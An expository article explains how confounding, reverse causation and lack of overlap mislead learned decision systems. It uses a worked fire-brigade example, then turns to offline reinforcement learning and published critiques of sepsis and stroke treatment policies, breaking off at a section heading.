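# Reverse causation and spurious correlation in learned decision systems

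## The fire-brigade example and the causal ideas behind it

A spurious correlation is an association between two variables that does not reflect an effect of one on the other, so it can vanish or reverse when someone acts on it. Reverse causation is the more specific mistake of reading A as a cause of B when B, or an early stage of B, caused A. Both are old topics in statistics, but they have become practical problems for learned decision systems, which are models trained on data and used to choose actions or guide the people who choose them. These systems help decide who gets a loan, what treatment a doctor considers and when a farm irrigates its fields.

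Learned decision systems often learn from records of what people did, and people tend to act when things are already going badly. They call an ambulance for someone who has collapsed, and they brake when a car pulls out in front of them. The records therefore contain many protective actions followed by bad outcomes, and a model fitted to them can treat the protective action as the cause of the harm.

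Statistics teachers commonly use fires to show that correlation does not imply causation. CUNY's *Causation and Lurking Variables*, a lesson from a university course, plots the number of firefighters sent to fires in an unnamed city against the damage done, and explains that the seriousness of the fire drives both. Lumen Learning's *Causation and Lurking Variables* contains the same lesson. TIBCO's *Spurious Correlation*, a manual for a commercial statistics package, adds that the correlation gives no reason to think that calling fewer firemen would lower the losses. Sophia's *Causal Fallacies*, from another online course, classifies the example as "reversed association" and uses other cases to illustrate lurking variables. None of the four credits anyone with inventing the example. They disagree about what kind of error it is, and the answer depends on how the damage is recorded, which is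 easier to see with numbers.

### A thousand fires

The figures here are invented. A town has 1,000 fires, 800 small and 200 large. Residents call the brigade to 80 of the small fires and 180 of the large ones. Damage is in thousands of dollars.

| | Small fires | Large fires | All fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade called | 80 fires, mean damage 5 | 180 fires, mean damage 100 | 260 fires, mean damage 70.8 |
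| Brigade not called | 720 fires, mean damage 10 | 20 fires, mean damage 200 | 740 fires, mean damage 15.1 |
| Either | 800 fires | 200 fires | 1,000 fires, mean damage 29.6 |

In each of the first two columns, calling the brigade halves the average damage. In the last column, the fires the brigade attended did nearly five times as much damage on average as the fires it did not. These averages are (80 × 5 + 180 × 100) / 260 ≈ 70.8 and (720 × 10 + 20 × 200) / 740 ≈ 15.1. About 69 percent of the attended fires were large, against under 3 percent of the unattended ones, so the last column is mostly a comparison of large fires with small ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

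Suppose the town trains a system on a log that records only whether anyone called the brigade and how much damage the fire did. The system predicts the damage for each action and recommends the one with the lower prediction. It recommends not calling, for which it predicts damage of 15.1 thousand per fire. The town follows the advice, so all 800 small fires burn unattended and do 10 thousand of damage each, and all 200 large ones do 200 thousand each. Average damage rises from 29.6 thousand per fire under the town's old habits to 48 thousand, although the system had predicted that it would fall by about half.

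A column for fire size would have prevented this, provided the model used it. The model's prediction was accurate, since unattended fires in the log did average 15.1. The mistake was using that average to estimate what would happen if nobody called.

### Seeing and doing

The two questions need different notation. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, distinguish conditioning on a variable from intervening on it. Conditioning means looking only at the cases where the variable happened to take some value, while intervening means fixing the value, which changes the system. P(damage | call) describes damage among the fires to which somebody called the brigade, while P(damage | do(call)) describes the damage that would occur if the brigade were called to every fire, regardless of what would normally prompt a call.

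Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had used the "do" expression since 1995, at first interchangeably with "set". His case for needing new notation at all is that probability theory has no way to write down "symptoms do not cause diseases". It can express that the two go together, and that is all. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, give the example of a barometer. A low reading makes rain more likely in the sense that someone who sees it should expect rain. Pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather. (They put the probability of rain after pushing the needle at zero. That must be a slip, since by their own rules it should be whatever the chance of rain was anyway.)

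A causal diagram for the fires has three variables: fire size, the call and damage. One arrow runs from fire size to the call, because people phone when the flames are high, and another runs from fire size to damage. The third runs from the call to damage, because the brigade comes and puts water on the fire, and this is the effect the town cares about. Two paths therefore connect the call with damage: the direct arrow, and a path that goes backwards from the call to fire size and then forwards to damage. The second is what Pearl calls a backdoor path, meaning one that begins with an arrow pointing into the action. P(damage | call) combines the associations from both paths.

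An intervention removes the arrow from size to call. If an automatic alarm calls the brigade to every fire, the fire's size no longer affects whether the call is made. The other two arrows remain. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the effect of intervening from this diagram, and their derivation applies directly to average damage. Let D be damage, c the action (call or no call) and s the size, and let a subscript m mark quantities in the modified diagram.

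1. By definition, E[D | do(c)] = Eₘ[D | c].
2. Splitting by size gives Σₛ Eₘ[D | c, s] · Pₘ(s | c).
3. In the modified diagram size has no influence on the call, so Pₘ(s | c) = Pₘ(s).
4. Removing the arrow leaves the mix of fires alone, so Pₘ(s) = P(s). It also leaves alone what a fire of a given size does with or without a brigade, so Eₘ[D | c, s] = E[D | c, s].

Putting these together yields the adjustment formula:

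E[D | do(c)] = Σₛ E[D | c, s] · P(s)

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from a log that includes fire size. Always calling the brigade gives 5 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 24 thousand per fire, while never calling it gives 10 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2 = 48 thousand.

The misleading averages of 70.8 and 15.1 use the same four cell means as the formula, but weight them by P(s | c) instead of P(s). The weights for small and large fires are 0.31 and 0.69 among attended fires and 0.97 and 0.03 among unattended fires, while the town's actual mix is 0.8 and 0.2. Because the error comes entirely from these weights, several of the later corrections amount to reweighting the records.

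Step 4 can fail if the intervention has side effects, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell note that they assume it has none. A brigade that attends every small fire may have no engine left for a large one, and then the figure of 100 for an attended large fire no longer holds. The figure of 24 holds only if the brigade can handle nearly four times its current number of calls.

If the town had tossed a coin at each fire to decide whether to call the brigade, the fire's size would not have affected the decision, and the plain comparison would have been right. This is the reason to run randomized experiments, and something close to one exists for firefighting. *Landmark Residential Fire Study Shows How Crew Sizes and Arrival Times Influence* (2010) reports more than 60 controlled burns that NIST, the US standards agency, ran in a purpose-built two-storey house. The researchers set the crew size at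 two to five people. Four-person crews finished 22 standard tasks 30 percent faster than two-person crews, and got water onto a similar-sized fire 15 percent faster. The experiments measured time and only inferred damage from it, and they covered only low-hazard houses. Still, they suggest that larger crews reduce damage, which is the opposite of the pattern in the classroom scatterplot. The results differ because nobody in the experiments chose the crew size to suit the fire.

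The reversal also happens in real records. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of cases and a less invasive puncture procedure in 83 percent. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93 against 87 percent) and large ones (73 against 69 percent). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it for most of the large stones, where both treatments succeeded less often. Adjusted for stone size, the success rates are 83.2 percent for surgery and 78.2 percent for the puncture.

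Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through the same counts under a different story, with a drug in place of surgery and the patient's sex in place of stone size, and get the same answer. They then change the third variable to blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug itself affects. Now there is no arrow into the treatment, so there is nothing to adjust for and the crude comparison is correct. The corresponding mistake with fires would be to sort them by the total area burned by the end. A prompt call keeps some fires small that would have grown, so comparing only fires of equal final area would hide part of that benefit. The formula should use the fire's size at the moment when someone decided whether to call.

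The formula works only with the right diagram, and the data alone do not supply that diagram. In this example, someone has to know that the fire's size comes before the call. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) states the general principle that every causal conclusion from observational records rests on some causal assumption that those records cannot test.

### Confounding, reverse causation and chance

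Fire size in this example is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Looser definitions are common. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (2026), a guide to studying drug effects in whole populations, describes confounding as distortion by a third variable "related to both" exposure and outcome. Pearl objects to definitions that rest on association alone, because a variable on the path from action to outcome also satisfies them. For example, how soon water reaches the flames is related to both the call and the damage, but it is how the call affects the damage. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) adds an explicit third condition, that a confounder must not be a step between the exposure and the harm. If a drug causes heart attacks by raising blood pressure, adjusting for the raised blood pressure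 would distort the estimate of the drug's effect.

Confounding by indication arises when people take an action because the danger is already high. Hammad and colleagues give the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack has already risen, so insulin can look like a cause of heart attacks. The fire-brigade example fits this description because residents call the brigade when a fire is large. Much confounding arises in other ways. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, but the sales are not a response to the crime.

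This form of confounding is especially hard to remove. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a 2018 reporting guideline, notes that epidemiologists have called it "intractable". The choice of treatment depends above all on the outcome that one professional expects for one patient. A neighbour looking at a fire makes a similar judgement from the colour of the smoke, the wind and the gas canisters she knows are in the garage, and a log that records only "small" or "large" preserves little of this. If residents also pick out the worst of the large fires to call about, adjusting for the two size classes will leave some of the bias in place. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (2019) reviewed 117 articles on bias in drug studies. Of these, 38 mentioned confounding by indication, more than any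 other subtype of confounding, though this count doesn't show how often the bias changes a result.

In drug research, reverse causation is called protopathic bias. It occurs when doctors prescribe a drug for early symptoms of a disease that they have not yet diagnosed. *Reverse causation bias* (2024), a simulation study, uses the example of tacrolimus, an ointment for eczema. A rare skin lymphoma can look like eczema at first, so doctors treat it with steroids, may move on to tacrolimus when the steroids fail, and sometimes recognise the lymphoma only years later. The records then show the cancer after the ointment, even though the patient had the cancer first.

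It can be hard to tell which of these is at work. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* (2021) describes a Finnish study in which men who took diuretics had 2.61 times the hazard of dying from prostate cancer compared with men who did not. The association was strongest, at 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less before follow-up ended. If the drug caused the deaths, it would more plausibly do so after long and heavy use, so the pattern looks more like doctors prescribing diuretics to men who were already very ill. The paper treats the case as confounding by indication, but reverse causation would describe it equally well if the advancing cancer prompted the prescriptions.

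Chance is different from all of these. Sophia's example is Paul the octopus, who "predicted" 12 of 14 football results by choosing between two boxes of food. A search through thousands of DNA markers will likewise turn up some that match a disease by accident. Chance associations tend to fade as data accumulate, but confounding does not. A log of a million fires in the same proportions would give 70.8 and 15.1 again, with smaller error bars. The *Causal Reasoning Book*, a textbook on causal methods for computing systems, warns more generally that wrong assumptions still lead to a wrong answer with unlimited data, and to higher statistical confidence in it.

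The CUNY course explains the fire correlation by a lurking variable, while the Sophia course calls it a reversed association. A fire first reaches some size, then somebody may or may not see it and call, and then more of the building burns. Because the fire's size comes before both the call and the later damage and influences both, the example is confounding by fire size, not reverse causation.

But suppose the log has a single figure for damage, perhaps from an insurer who visited a week later. That figure combines what burned before the call, which helped prompt it, with what burned afterwards, which the call affected. Damage therefore seems to be both a cause and an effect of calling. An analyst who asks which came first can reasonably answer "the damage", and the correlation then looks like reverse causation. A causal diagram would need arrows in both directions between the two variables,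 but the adjustment formula assumes a diagram without such loops. Recording early and late damage separately removes the loop. Early damage becomes one more measure of how large the fire was when someone decided whether to call.

Both courses therefore describe the same causal arrow. In Sophia's explanation, a severe fire brings the firefighters, and CUNY's lurking variable is that same severity. The courses differ on whether severity and damage count as one variable or two. The lymphoma case can be analyzed in the same way. Undiagnosed lymphoma leads both to the prescription and to the later diagnosis, so if events are dated more finely, the case is one of confounding by an early stage of the outcome.

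Social scientists used this ordering in an early test for spurious correlation. Nowak (1959), in *Some Problems of Causal Interpretation of Statistical Relationships*, credits the test to a 1950 work by Kendall and Lazarsfeld. They called a correlation spurious if it disappears when the analyst holds constant a third variable that came before the supposed cause. Fire size meets the timing requirement, but when it is held constant, the correlation changes sign rather than disappearing. TIBCO's manual allows for either result.

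### From prediction to action

An insurer who only wants to know how much money to set aside can use a correlation without knowing what causes it. For that purpose, "brigade called" is an excellent predictor. Learning that someone called should raise the insurer's estimate for a fire from 29.6 thousand to 70.8 thousand, and the estimate will be right on average as long as residents keep calling as they always have. Pearl notes that ordinary statistical methods handle such tasks well while conditions stay the same.

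Acting on a model's prediction changes the conditions under which the model learned. The *Causal Reasoning Book* gives a similar example, in which a model predicts soil moisture on a farm. The farmer has always irrigated on very hot days, so in the records hot days go with moist soil, and the model learns this correctly. When a very hot day is forecast, the model predicts moist soil, the farm skips irrigation, and the crop dries out. Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, because the same farmer had watered those fields too. There are no data from the new way of irrigating until somebody tries it.

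In research on learned decision systems, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. The residents' unwritten policy is to call for 10 percent of small fires and 90 percent of large ones. Logged data, such as the records of the thousand fires, describe the situations earlier decision-makers faced, the actions they took and the outcomes. Given the cell means, one can calculate the expected damage under any policy by weighting the two actions within each fire size by how often the policy takes them. For the residents' policy this is 0.8 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.2 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200) = 29.6, which matches the log. Calling for every large fire and no small ones would give 28. Always calling would give 24, and it is the best policy only because calls cost nothing in this example.

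Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It often has an outside cause, as when a model built in a town of brick houses is used in a town of timber ones. In the fire example, the system's own advice is enough to cause it. Once people stop calling the brigade, the share of large fires among unattended fires rises from under 3 percent to 20 percent, and the mean damage from unattended fires rises from 15.1 to 48, even though the fires themselves are the same as before.

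Finally, overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, is the condition that every action was sometimes taken in every kind of situation. Hernán and Robins (2020) give it its own section in *Causal Inference*. UC Davis' *observational studies*, a course handout, lists it among three conditions for estimating effects from observational data. The other two are exchangeability, meaning that no unmeasured confounding remains, and consistency, which links the outcomes in the records to the outcomes that the hypothetical question is about.

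The fire log has little overlap. Residents left only 20 large fires unattended, and the figure of 200 thousand rests entirely on them. The more reliably a town calls for help with large fires, the fewer such cases its records will contain. If residents had called for all 200 large fires, that cell of the table would be empty. We could still estimate the damage from always calling, but we could not estimate the 48 thousand for never calling without some outside assumption about how large fires burn when left alone. The 20 fires may also have gone unreported because they were in remote barns with nobody nearby, in which case they differ from other large fires in more than the missing call. Any resulting error would matter because large fires account for 40 of the 48 thousand.

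## Policies learned from records of past decisions

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from logged data without trying actions in the world. It is most attractive where trial and error would be dangerous. A hospital can't let a program experiment with drug doses on critically ill patients, but it has years of records of what doctors gave and which patients survived. Doctors treat the sickest patients most intensively, so heavy treatment is followed by many deaths in these records, the same structure as in the fire log.

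### From a correlation to an action

Most of these methods estimate the value of each action, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. A reward is a number that scores what happens, for example +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the program starts with arbitrary values and goes through the log many times. For each record it moves Q(s, a) closer to

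r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Once the values converge, the learned policy takes the action with the highest value in each situation.

A fire involves a single decision, so the second term disappears and Q is the average reward. If the reward is minus the damage and the log omits fire size, Q(call) is −70.8 and Q(no call) is −15.1, so a town following Q-learning would again make the mistake of not calling.

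In problems with more steps, the error spreads backward because the maximum estimated value at one step is used in the target for the step before. If the program overrates withholding treatment on Tuesday, it will also overrate the actions on Monday that led to that choice.

### More data and more caution

Suppose for simplicity that each fire does exactly the average damage of its cell in the table. The estimate of 15.1 for unattended fires then has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12.9 to 17.4 with 1,000 fires, and about 14.9 to 15.4 with 100,000. The true average damage under a policy of never calling is 48, far outside both intervals.

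Some actions appear rarely in a log, so their estimated values are noisy, and an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated by chance. The usual remedy in offline methods is pessimism, a penalty on the value of actions whose estimates are uncertain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a common example.

If the penalty in the town example is k standard errors, the estimated cost is 15.1 + 1.1k for not calling and 70.8 + 2.7k for calling. Not calling has the lower estimated cost for every k, and the gap widens as the penalty increases, partly because the log contains nearly three times as many unattended fires as attended ones.

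Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) explain in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* why this kind of caution misses the problem. An action's value can be uncertain because the world is random, because data are limited, or because several different worlds would have produced the same log. They call the last kind delphic uncertainty, and it remains even with infinite data. The town's log fits the real world, where fire size drives both calls and damage. It also fits a world where all fires start out alike and some turn out badly by chance, but the brigade's arrival makes a bad outcome far more likely. Never calling the brigade costs 48 thousand per fire in the real world and 15.1 thousand in the other.

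Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, determine exactly when a log has lost too much information for off-policy evaluation, which estimates from logged data how well a policy other than the recorded one would do. One method, importance sampling, weights each record by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old decision-makers would. Lee and colleagues prove that a log that merges several situations into one kind of record is certain to support the evaluation only if the weights are equal across those situations.

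For the policy of never calling, an unattended small fire has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and an unattended large fire 1/0.1 = 10. If the log records fire sizes, the weighted average is correct, at (720 × 1.11 × 10 + 20 × 10 × 200) / 1,000 ≈ 48. Without sizes, nobody can tell which records should have a weight of 10, and as Lee and colleagues note, no number of additional samples restores the distinction.

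A penalty that targets confounding directly can help somewhat. Pace and colleagues trained several models on the same records, each with different assumptions about the hidden variable, and penalised actions whose estimated values varied across the models. They tested the method on records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, removing up to 14 variables that affect treatment, such as age and diagnosis. With nothing removed, CQL scored 68.2 and their method 67.6, a difference within the margin of error. With all 14 removed, CQL fell to 59.3 and their method to 62.2, so the penalty recovered about a third of what CQL had lost. These scores are off-policy estimates that use the removed variables, but they can't account for anything the hospital never recorded.

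The same penalty might not help the town. If the models cover only the two worlds above, weighted equally, calling has the higher average cost (47.4 thousand against 31.6 thousand), and the models' estimates of its cost also differ more. The result depends on which worlds the designers think to include. Other methods derive bounds on a policy's value from an assumed limit on the hidden confounding.

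### Asking a sequence model for a good outcome

Some systems choose actions without estimating their values. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is a sequence model of the kind used for text, trained on logged situations, actions and outcomes. The user specifies a good outcome, and the model produces the action that usually accompanied such outcomes in the log.

Suppose the town trains such a model on the log without fire sizes and asks for damage of 10 thousand or less. The fires in the log that meet this target are exactly the 800 small ones. Residents called the brigade to 80 of them, so the model calls it 10 percent of the time, whatever the size of the fire. Average damage is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 thousand for small fires and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 190 thousand for large ones. The average over all fires is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 190 = 45.6 thousand, compared with 29.6 thousand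 under the residents' habits.

Damage rises for two reasons. A model that called the brigade at the residents' overall rate of 26 percent, regardless of fire size, would not call for most large fires, and this alone would raise damage to 41.8 thousand. Asking the model for a good outcome causes the rest of the increase, because it shifts the model towards what people do at small fires. The brigade does not affect whether a fire meets this target, because small fires meet it with or without help and large ones never do.

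The policy also depends on the target. Requesting damage of 5 thousand or less would select only the 80 attended small fires, so the model would call every time. That is the best policy, but the model would follow it only because every selected fire was attended, which is a bad reason.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating the actions from successful cases, if done exactly, can't make a policy worse. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by Q(s, a)/V(s), where Q is the success rate after that action in situation s and V is the average success rate there. Actions with above-average success rates become more common, and those with below-average rates become less common. When the actions have similar success rates, the policy changes little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent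 of the time, and one round of the method closes only 1 percent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better option.

However, the theorem assumes that the old policy chose its actions from the same situation s that the new policy observes. Here, residents decided whether to call the brigade based on the size of the fire, which the log omits. The recorded success rates are 31 percent with the brigade and 97 percent without, and the formula gives 0.26 × 0.31/0.80 ≈ 0.10. The arithmetic is the same as in the proof, but these success rates don't measure the effects of the actions.

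Sequence models can also fail without a hidden cause when outcomes depend heavily on chance, as *Success Conditioning* and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) both discuss. Every lottery winner bought a ticket, so a model asked for great wealth may recommend buying tickets. Russo simulates 100 options, one with a dependable average reward of 0.9 and 99 with erratic rewards averaging 0.5. Defining success by a moderately high threshold helps find the dependable option, but a very high threshold selects the erratic ones, which occasionally reach it. *You Can't Count on Luck* lists this problem among the limitations that more scale and data can't fix. In medicine, a Decision Transformer audited by Ren and Liao lowered the dose of blood-pressure drugs as patients' lactate rose, which is a sign of failing circulation.

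### A missing variable and an empty cell

So far the log has lacked a column for fire size. Suppose it has one, but residents called the brigade to all 200 large fires. The log then has no hidden confounder, but it lacks overlap because it contains no large fires that were left alone. The program must still estimate the damage from leaving one alone. If it uses a table that starts at zero, that entry stays at zero damage, the best possible value. A neural network would extrapolate, perhaps from the 720 small fires that burned unattended and did 10 thousand of damage each. In either case, leaving a large fire alone looks better than calling the brigade, after which the damage is 100 thousand.

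The resulting advice is much the same as when size is missing, but the remedy is different. Pessimism works well when a cell is empty, because an action with no records gets a heavy penalty and the policy falls back on calling, as residents always did. An analyst can also find the empty cell by counting records. A missing confounder leaves no such gap. No statistical check can confirm that the data include every confounder, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, so people who know the disease have to judge whether they do.

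### The AI Clinician and its critics

Most of the medical work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much to give, and both treatments can do harm.

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published a system called the Artificial Intelligence Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. The system divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and assigned each period to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Its 25 possible actions combined five levels of each of two treatments. It estimated from the records how patients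 moved between states after each action, then searched for the policy that gave patients the best chance of survival. By the system's own evaluation, the best learned policy did much better than the doctors.

The original team had rebuilt the model 500 times. Jeter and colleagues noticed in the published results that, in most of these versions, a policy of giving neither fluids nor vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' decisions. It's hard to believe that septic patients would do better on average without either treatment.

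Jeter and colleagues partly blame the evaluation, which used importance sampling. When a patient died despite good care, the death counted fully against the doctors, but it barely affected the learned policy's score if the policy would have treated that patient differently. The researchers also rebuilt the system from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch, the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence of how the original would have behaved, because it concerns only one patient and the rebuilt system used different patients and one-hour periods. The no-drug result is stronger evidence because it comes from the original paper.

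Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, found a similar pattern in 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. They attribute this to a lack of overlap in the data, since nearly all such patients received aggressive treatment. Many of them died, so the policies favoured an option that doctors had rarely or never tried. In another experiment, a program that could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than the doctors, because ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend for patients it had learned to recognise as needing more care. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

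They also found that the evaluations barely distinguished between policies. When a policy always makes the same recommendation for a given state, importance sampling discards every patient whose doctors departed from the policy even once in up to 20 decisions. Some estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100. Estimates from a fitted model of the patients varied less but were far too optimistic. The model predicted a value of about 70, although about 50 would have meant that no patient died. The learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment had similar median scores under the more stable versions of importance sampling.

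Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, identify the other fault, a missing confounder. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from the same database. The database contained measurements of severity, but sorting patients into a limited number of states grouped some who were in septic shock with others who were not. Within such a state, doctors gave more drugs to the sicker patients, who also died more often, so treatment looked harmful. A column for fire size would cause the same problem if it put small and large fires in a single category.

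Liu and colleagues compared the doctors' policy with one that gave no vasopressors and at most 100 millilitres of fluid every four hours. The two policies' estimated values did not differ significantly. The researchers' learned policy scored higher than both, and according to its value estimates, 69.9 percent of the doctors' recorded actions were worse than the recommended one, with 99 percent confidence. They calculated that confidence by repeatedly resampling the same records, so it accounts only for random error, not for the bias they had identified.

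To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues grouped patients by the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes, which made the states more uniform. But the comparison with near-zero treatment already used these improved states, which suggests that much of the bias remained. The bias also affected different recommendations in different ways. For patients in septic shock, the learned policy chose the largest volumes of fluid more often than doctors did, but the highest doses of vasopressors less often.

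### How a stroke policy seemed to improve on doctors

More recent work uses better evaluation methods, but the same error can affect them too. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals with ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel in the brain. The learned policy chose among six drug strategies in the acute phase and again at discharge. Its reward depended mostly on disability three months later, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

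Rhee judged the policies by fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the value of one fixed policy in four steps.

1. Start with arbitrary values for every situation and action.
2. For each record, take the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over the actions that the policy under evaluation would take there. Q-learning uses the maximum at this point.
3. Fit new values to these targets, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.
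4. Average the values of the policy's chosen actions over the patients' starting situations.

Using the values that the learning algorithm produced takes less computation. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that this gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. But fitted Q-evaluation works from the same log, so if the fire log lacks sizes, it estimates the cost of never calling at 15.1 thousand, as the original system did.

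With a standard reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the larger gain is only about 0.06 of a point. A reader who saw only the p-value might still have concluded that the policy was an improvement.

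Researchers often test such a result with an E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It asks how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An association can have a high E-value and still be due entirely to confounding. In the fire log, damage exceeded 50 thousand in 69 percent of attended fires and 2.7 percent of unattended ones. That is a risk ratio of about 26, which gives an E-value of about 51, yet fire size explains the whole association. The E-value is the strength a confounder would need to explain the association away, and someone who knows about fires still has to judge whether one that strong exists.

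Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, but calculated the risk ratio behind it in an unusual way, by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. This E-value rises as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same, so it is not comparable with E-values from ordinary studies.

Rhee attributes the problem to the reward and calls it reward-embedded confounding. Patients who arrive with severe strokes get more intensive treatment and end up more disabled, so the final disability score largely reflects how ill they were at the start. To remove the effect of initial severity, Rhee trained a model to predict disability from 743 characteristics recorded before treatment. The model explained about 70 percent of the variation in disability. Rhee then used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the reward.

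The fire log shows why this might help. Suppose a clerk who knows each fire's size subtracts the average damage for that size, 9.5 thousand for small fires and 110 thousand for large ones, and then deletes the size column. Attended fires now average 8.3 thousand less damage than is typical for their size, and unattended fires 2.9 thousand more. Calling the brigade therefore appears to reduce damage by 11.2 thousand, whereas before the correction it appeared to increase damage by 55.6 thousand. The sign is now right, but the true reduction is 24 thousand. Residents call the brigade for nearly all large fires, so the average damage for large fires already reflects most of the brigade's effect, and subtracting that average removes part of the benefit. Rhee recognises this risk and estimates that the correction could remove up to 27 percent of a real treatment effect.

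| Reward used | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Predicted disability subtracted | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Predicted disability and predicted deterioration subtracted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

In the fully corrected version, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero. Correcting only the final disability score lowered the estimate to −0.0065. Correcting the deterioration penalty as well raised it again, although this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.279).

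There is some reason to doubt Rhee's explanation, though not the conclusion that the gain was unreliable. Predictions made from a patient's condition on arrival don't depend on the treatment that follows. Subtracting them from the disability scores therefore raises the true value of every policy by the same amount and can't change the true difference between two fixed policies. The subtraction could change the estimated difference only if the fitted values failed to separate severity from the effect of treatment, or if training on the new reward produced a different policy. The corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which might account for part of the fall. But the gain also fell, from 0.0133 to −0.0004, in Rhee's analysis of 35,744 patients with disability scores after one year, where the two final rewards differed only in what was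 subtracted.

Rhee also tried five families of algorithms under a common reward and found no evidence that any of them improved on the doctors' decisions. This may be partly because the existing care left little to improve. More than 80 percent of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, already received the recommended blood thinners.

### Time steps that put the effect before the cause

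The problems so far come from what doctors knew and how they acted. Researchers can also create reverse causation while preparing the data. Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, and most studies divide these events into equal periods. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour periods, a convention that they trace to the AI Clinician. (Their count includes Jeter and colleagues, who in fact used one-hour periods.)

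Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 1:00 and a nurse raises the insulin at 1:10. If the data combine everything between noon and 4:00, the program may treat the average blood sugar for that period as the level the nurse responded to, although the average includes readings taken after the insulin began to work. To avoid this, researchers often pair each treatment with the measurements from the previous period. But then the insulin appears to follow the normal morning readings and to come before the jump that prompted it, so it appears to raise blood sugar.

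Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often resampling records into fixed time periods reverses the apparent order of cause and effect. They studied intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a dose change followed a blood-sugar reading in the same period, resampling reversed their apparent order in more than 70 percent of cases. The problem was common with one-hour periods and grew worse with longer ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

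They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. They trained three algorithms on the same simulated records, either with the original timing or after resampling, and let the resulting policies treat the virtual patients. All the policies trained on four-hour periods did worse than the policy that had generated the records, and some did up to 60 percent worse than policies trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal how poorly the policies performed. On data in two-hour or four-hour periods, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved.

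The simulation may exaggerate the damage, since its decisions came at random intervals unrelated to the patient's condition. Sun and Tang compared periods of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records, and the ranking depended on how they trained the policies. One-hour and two-hour periods did best overall under one of their two training methods. But they scored the policies by importance sampling, so their results are only off-policy estimates of how the policies would perform, and they too paired each treatment with the previous period's measurements.

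### The vasopressin study and the search for trials

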